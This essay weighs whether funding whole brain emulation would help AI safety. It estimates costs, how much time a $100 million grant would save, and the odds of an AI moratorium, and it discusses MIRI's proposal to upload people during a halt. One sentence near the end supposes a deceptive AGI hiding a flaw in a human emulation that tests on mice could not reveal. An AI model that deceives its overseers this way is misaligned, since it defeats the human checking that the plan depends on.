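If the price of computing halved every two years, an emulation would take 11 to 15 years to become as cheap as the person it was copied from. AI would also get cheaper during that time. The chips for one emulation could already run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, according to djbinder, or about 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips.

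His most extreme comparison is the cost of writing a 2,000-word memo. An AI model can produce the text for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours and cost about a million times as much. This exaggerates the difference, because a few cents pays only for the finished words. A model that researched and reasoned first might generate a thousand times as much text and cost tens of dollars, which is still less than a thousandth of what the emulation would cost.

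Emulations are therefore worth building only for jobs that require a human, and djbinder doubts that there are many. He thinks living people with AI tools could fill roles where some people might, for political reasons, trust a human emulation more than an AI. He also questions whether an emulation would deserve more trust, since developers will have studied, trained and tested their AI models far more thoroughly than any emulation, and small errors in an emulation's learning rules could produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

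This warning about early emulations is fair, but it compares them with AI models at their best. Developers could inspect every simulated neuron as easily as the numbers in a language model. If AI models were that well understood and tested, there would be little need for a moratorium.

### Compressing an emulation

Developers often make AI models cheaper to run by training a small network to imitate a large one, a process called distillation. Emulations could be distilled too, and the savings may be large. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. A single H100 GPU can do about that many neural-network operations a second. If a distilled emulation ran that efficiently, it might cost a few dollars an hour, much less than a human researcher.

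djbinder expects distillation to work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour. He is much less confident about how a person's beliefs and memories change over months or years, for the same reason that the thirty-second copies would struggle to learn. To provide examples of long-term change, someone would have to run the full emulation for a long time. Each subjective year would cost about $70 million at five times human speed. Developers could run many copies at once, but a record of ten continuous years of one life would still take two years to make.

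Someone would also have to live through these years to produce the training data. The main reason to prefer the distilled version to an ordinary AI model is that it has a known person's character, and that reason no longer holds if it departs from the original in ways nobody has tested.

### Emulations as specimens of human values

Researchers could instead study an emulation to learn about human values, and use what they learn to align an AI system. For this purpose, the emulation wouldn't have to be cheap or fast, and a few emulations might be enough. If people's values differ a lot, though, researchers would need to scan more people, and each scan destroys the person's brain.

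djbinder thinks the specimens would arrive too late for the most important decisions. He also thinks they would add little to what people can already learn from interviews, experiments and language models, which have absorbed an enormous amount of human moral reasoning. Work on the brain's reward circuits would produce results long before anyone finished an emulation.

Unlike a living person, an emulation could be reset between trials, so researchers could put the same moral choice to it a thousand times, changing one detail each time. This would show which details affect the person's judgement, and whether the reasons they give are the real ones. The experiments would be excellent psychology, but it isn't clear how they would help researchers give an AI system goals that reflect those judgements.

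The most ambitious use would be to find out what people would value after many years of reflection. djbinder considers this the hardest behaviour to emulate, speed up or check. Emulating ten years of one philosopher's thought would take two years and cost about $700 million. Nobody could tell whether a surprising conclusion came from wisdom or from a mistake in the emulation's learning rules.

### What a $100 million grant would save

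If AI development continues without restriction, djbinder sees no important role for emulations, because better and cheaper AI systems would already exist. He thinks funding makes most sense for a world where governments halt AI development and emulations arrive before the halt breaks down. In that world, an early grant would help only if emulations would have arrived too late without it.

He expects an AGI to redo most earlier research faster and better, so he estimates that all the field's work before AGI would save only a few months.

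| Years until AGI | Field's spending by then | Time saved by the whole field | Share due to a $100 million grant | Time saved by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 0.5 months | 50% | 0.25 months |
| 5 | $250 million | 1 month | 30% | 0.3 months |
| 10 | $600 million | 2 months | 15% | 0.3 months |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3 months | 3% | 0.1 months |

The grant therefore saves about 0.3 months, or nine days. The effect in the top row looks too large, since djbinder also says he expects basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. A field this small needs years to hire and train more people. If AGI arrives when the AI Futures Project forecasts, the grant would save almost no time.

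Suppose the halt has a chance h of collapsing in any month, and emulations take T months to build. The nine days matter only if the halt collapses after the earlier finishing date and before the later one. The chance of this is about

h × 0.3 × e⁻ʰᵀ.

The last factor is the chance that the halt lasts about T months, and the rest is the chance that it collapses during the nine days. If T is 12 months, the result depends on the average length of such a halt.

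| Average length of the halt | Chance that nine days make the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |
| 30 years | 0.1% |

The chance is highest, at 0.9%, when the average halt lasts as long as the work takes. A much shorter halt usually ends before anyone can finish an emulation, and a much longer one leaves plenty of time to finish even without the grant. Since nobody can know that the halt will be the right length, djbinder uses 0.3%.

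He then gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, and a 10% chance that a moratorium would be politically possible if they were. Together these make 1%. If emulations that arrived in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the grant reduces the risk by

0.3% × 1% × 10 = 0.0003 percentage points,

or three chances in a million.

Across the whole human population, a benefit of three in a million comes to about 24,000 lives saved on average, at roughly $4,000 each, which is similar to what the best global health charities spend to save a life. But djbinder thinks the grant probably isn't worth making compared with other ways of reducing existential risk. A $10 million grant looks better, because he expects it to save half as much time for a tenth of the money. A $1 billion grant looks much worse, because it would save only half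 a month.

The calculation also leaves out the harm from speeding up AI by 0.8 days, which djbinder treats as negligible. If delaying AGI by a year reduces the risk by one percentage point, AGI arriving 0.8 days sooner adds about 0.002 points, seven times as much as the grant removes. The grant would do more good than harm only if a year's delay reduced the risk by less than about 0.14 points. Both effects are tiny, but the harm may well be larger.

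### Which input drives the answer

All of these inputs are guesses. One way to see which matters most is to raise each to its highest possible value while holding the others fixed.

| Input | djbinder's value | Highest possible value | Result, in chances per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 0.3 months | 12 months | About 130 |
| Chance that emulations would be useful | 10% | 100% | 30 |
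| Chance of a moratorium | 10% | 100% | 30 |
| Reduction in risk | 10 points | 100 points | 30 |
| Chance that nine days make the difference | 0.3% | 0.9% | 9 |

The estimate of time saved could rise by far the most. No grant of this size could save the whole year, but 0.3 months may be too low. The slowest step after AGI is growing and testing neurons to find the learning rules, and a $100 million grant could pay for about a million of those tests in advance. If AGI could use the data, it might skip a batch of tests and save about two months. The benefit would then be 20 in a million, and the grant would probably be worth making by djbinder's standard.

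He agrees that research on the learning rules would be the most valuable thing to fund early, but he thinks it is the least likely to succeed, because almost nobody has tried it and it may need AI that doesn't exist yet. The data would also be useless if the experimenters measured the wrong molecules. An average saving of 0.3 months is equivalent to a 15% chance of saving two months, which isn't an unreasonable guess for an untried programme. A funder with good evidence that the chance was 50% should reach a different conclusion.

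Small disagreements also compound, because the calculation multiplies its five inputs. Doubling all five would make the answer 32 times as large, and halving them would divide it by 32. The calculation is better for finding where two people disagree than for ranking emulation precisely against other causes.

### Slowing AI down is different from stopping it

djbinder guessed the chance of a moratorium in April 2026, and support for restricting AI has grown since. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Other major developers supported the call, but policymakers had reached no consensus, according to White, in *AI leaders support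 call to slow pace of frontier development*.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed this in November with principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they include risk assessments before training, outside testing, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is used to help build its successor. Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

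One such delay is much too short for emulation, since it would take four to six of them to add up to the year that AGI would need. If several generations of models lay between AGI and superintelligence, and each were delayed, emulations might arrive in time without a moratorium. djbinder's calculation leaves this possibility out. However, each new model would be more capable than the last, so AI systems would still be far ahead of the emulations when they arrived.

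Some politicians want to go further. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Congressman Ro Khanna said in September that the United States should ban AI that improves itself. Common Dreams reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Either ban could suit emulation, because it might leave AGI available for neuroscience while preventing superintelligence. But both proposals are for American law, and a halt in only one country would give its rivals a chance to catch up.

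These proposals are a reason to raise djbinder's 10% chance of a moratorium somewhat. They don't change his conclusion by themselves, because even a 30% chance would make the benefit only nine in a million.

Past moratoriums also cast doubt on the assumption that a halt has the same chance of collapsing every month. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past technology moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became permanent bans. Its examples of the first kind include the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. If a halt on AI were equally likely to last about three months or forever, saving nine days would make a difference in only about 0.1% of cases, a third of djbinder's figure. But the gain-of-function moratorium lasted about three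 years, and an AI halt of that length would leave time for a one-year project.

The wording of a treaty would matter too. Even if the treaty exempted the computer running an emulation, a ban on research into new learning algorithms might cover the study of the brain's learning rules.

### The case for emulation during a moratorium

MIRI's leaders come close to the opposite view. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by the institute's chief executive, calls for an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than people. It adds that MIRI's best-known researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather use the halt to make people more intelligent, for example by uploading them, and leave alignment to those more intelligent people.

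On this view, the comparison with human wages is irrelevant, because no number of ordinary researchers would be enough. If emulations had a 50% chance of being useful and were expected to cut the risk by 50 percentage points, djbinder's formula would give a benefit of 75 in a million. That is 25 times his own answer, without changing his estimates of the time saved or the chance of a moratorium.

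The plan depends on enhancing emulations safely after making them. djbinder points out that making someone much more intelligent would change them far more than the drugs that already alter people's personalities. A commenter on the MIRI post feared that even the kindest person might destroy everyone by accident after millions of subjective years with enormous power. Another suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them slowly, so that none got far ahead of the rest. That would reduce the danger from a single bad choice, but it would multiply the cost and take longer, and a fragile halt might not last that long.

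Enhanced people might also make the original problem worse. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes predicts that people with enhanced intelligence would be better at both building dangerous AI and aligning it, leaving the world in much the same position. A moratorium would help if it stopped them from building dangerous AI, but its inspectors would have to restrain people more intelligent than themselves.

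If people could trust an AGI to do the neuroscience and build an emulation, they could perhaps trust it to work on alignment directly. The best reply, made by the commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay, is that scientists can check an emulation against a real animal. Emulation is therefore most useful if AGI is reliable only at work that people can check. That seems quite possible, though a deceptive AGI could still hide a flaw in a human emulation that no test on mice would reveal.

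One commenter on the MIRI post suggested letting AI advance far enough to help with uploading and then halting its development. A halt that begins later can be shorter. If a halt has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting the one year that AGI might need, but only an 11% chance of lasting the 21 years from 2027 to Schons's date. But waiting for AGI means accepting much of the danger that the halt is meant to prevent.

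The same commenter argued that funders should start training uploading researchers now, so that they would be ready to use a halt. This would matter little if the halt were permanent, because the field could grow during it, but more if the halt were limited or fragile. In the 21-year example, each year saved would raise the chance of finishing by about 1.2 percentage points, four times the 0.3% that djbinder uses. This is a better argument for early funding than saving AGI nine days, but it applies only to a halt that begins before AGI. A researcher who started training today would need several years to become useful, and the AI Futures Project forecasts that AGI will arrive before then.
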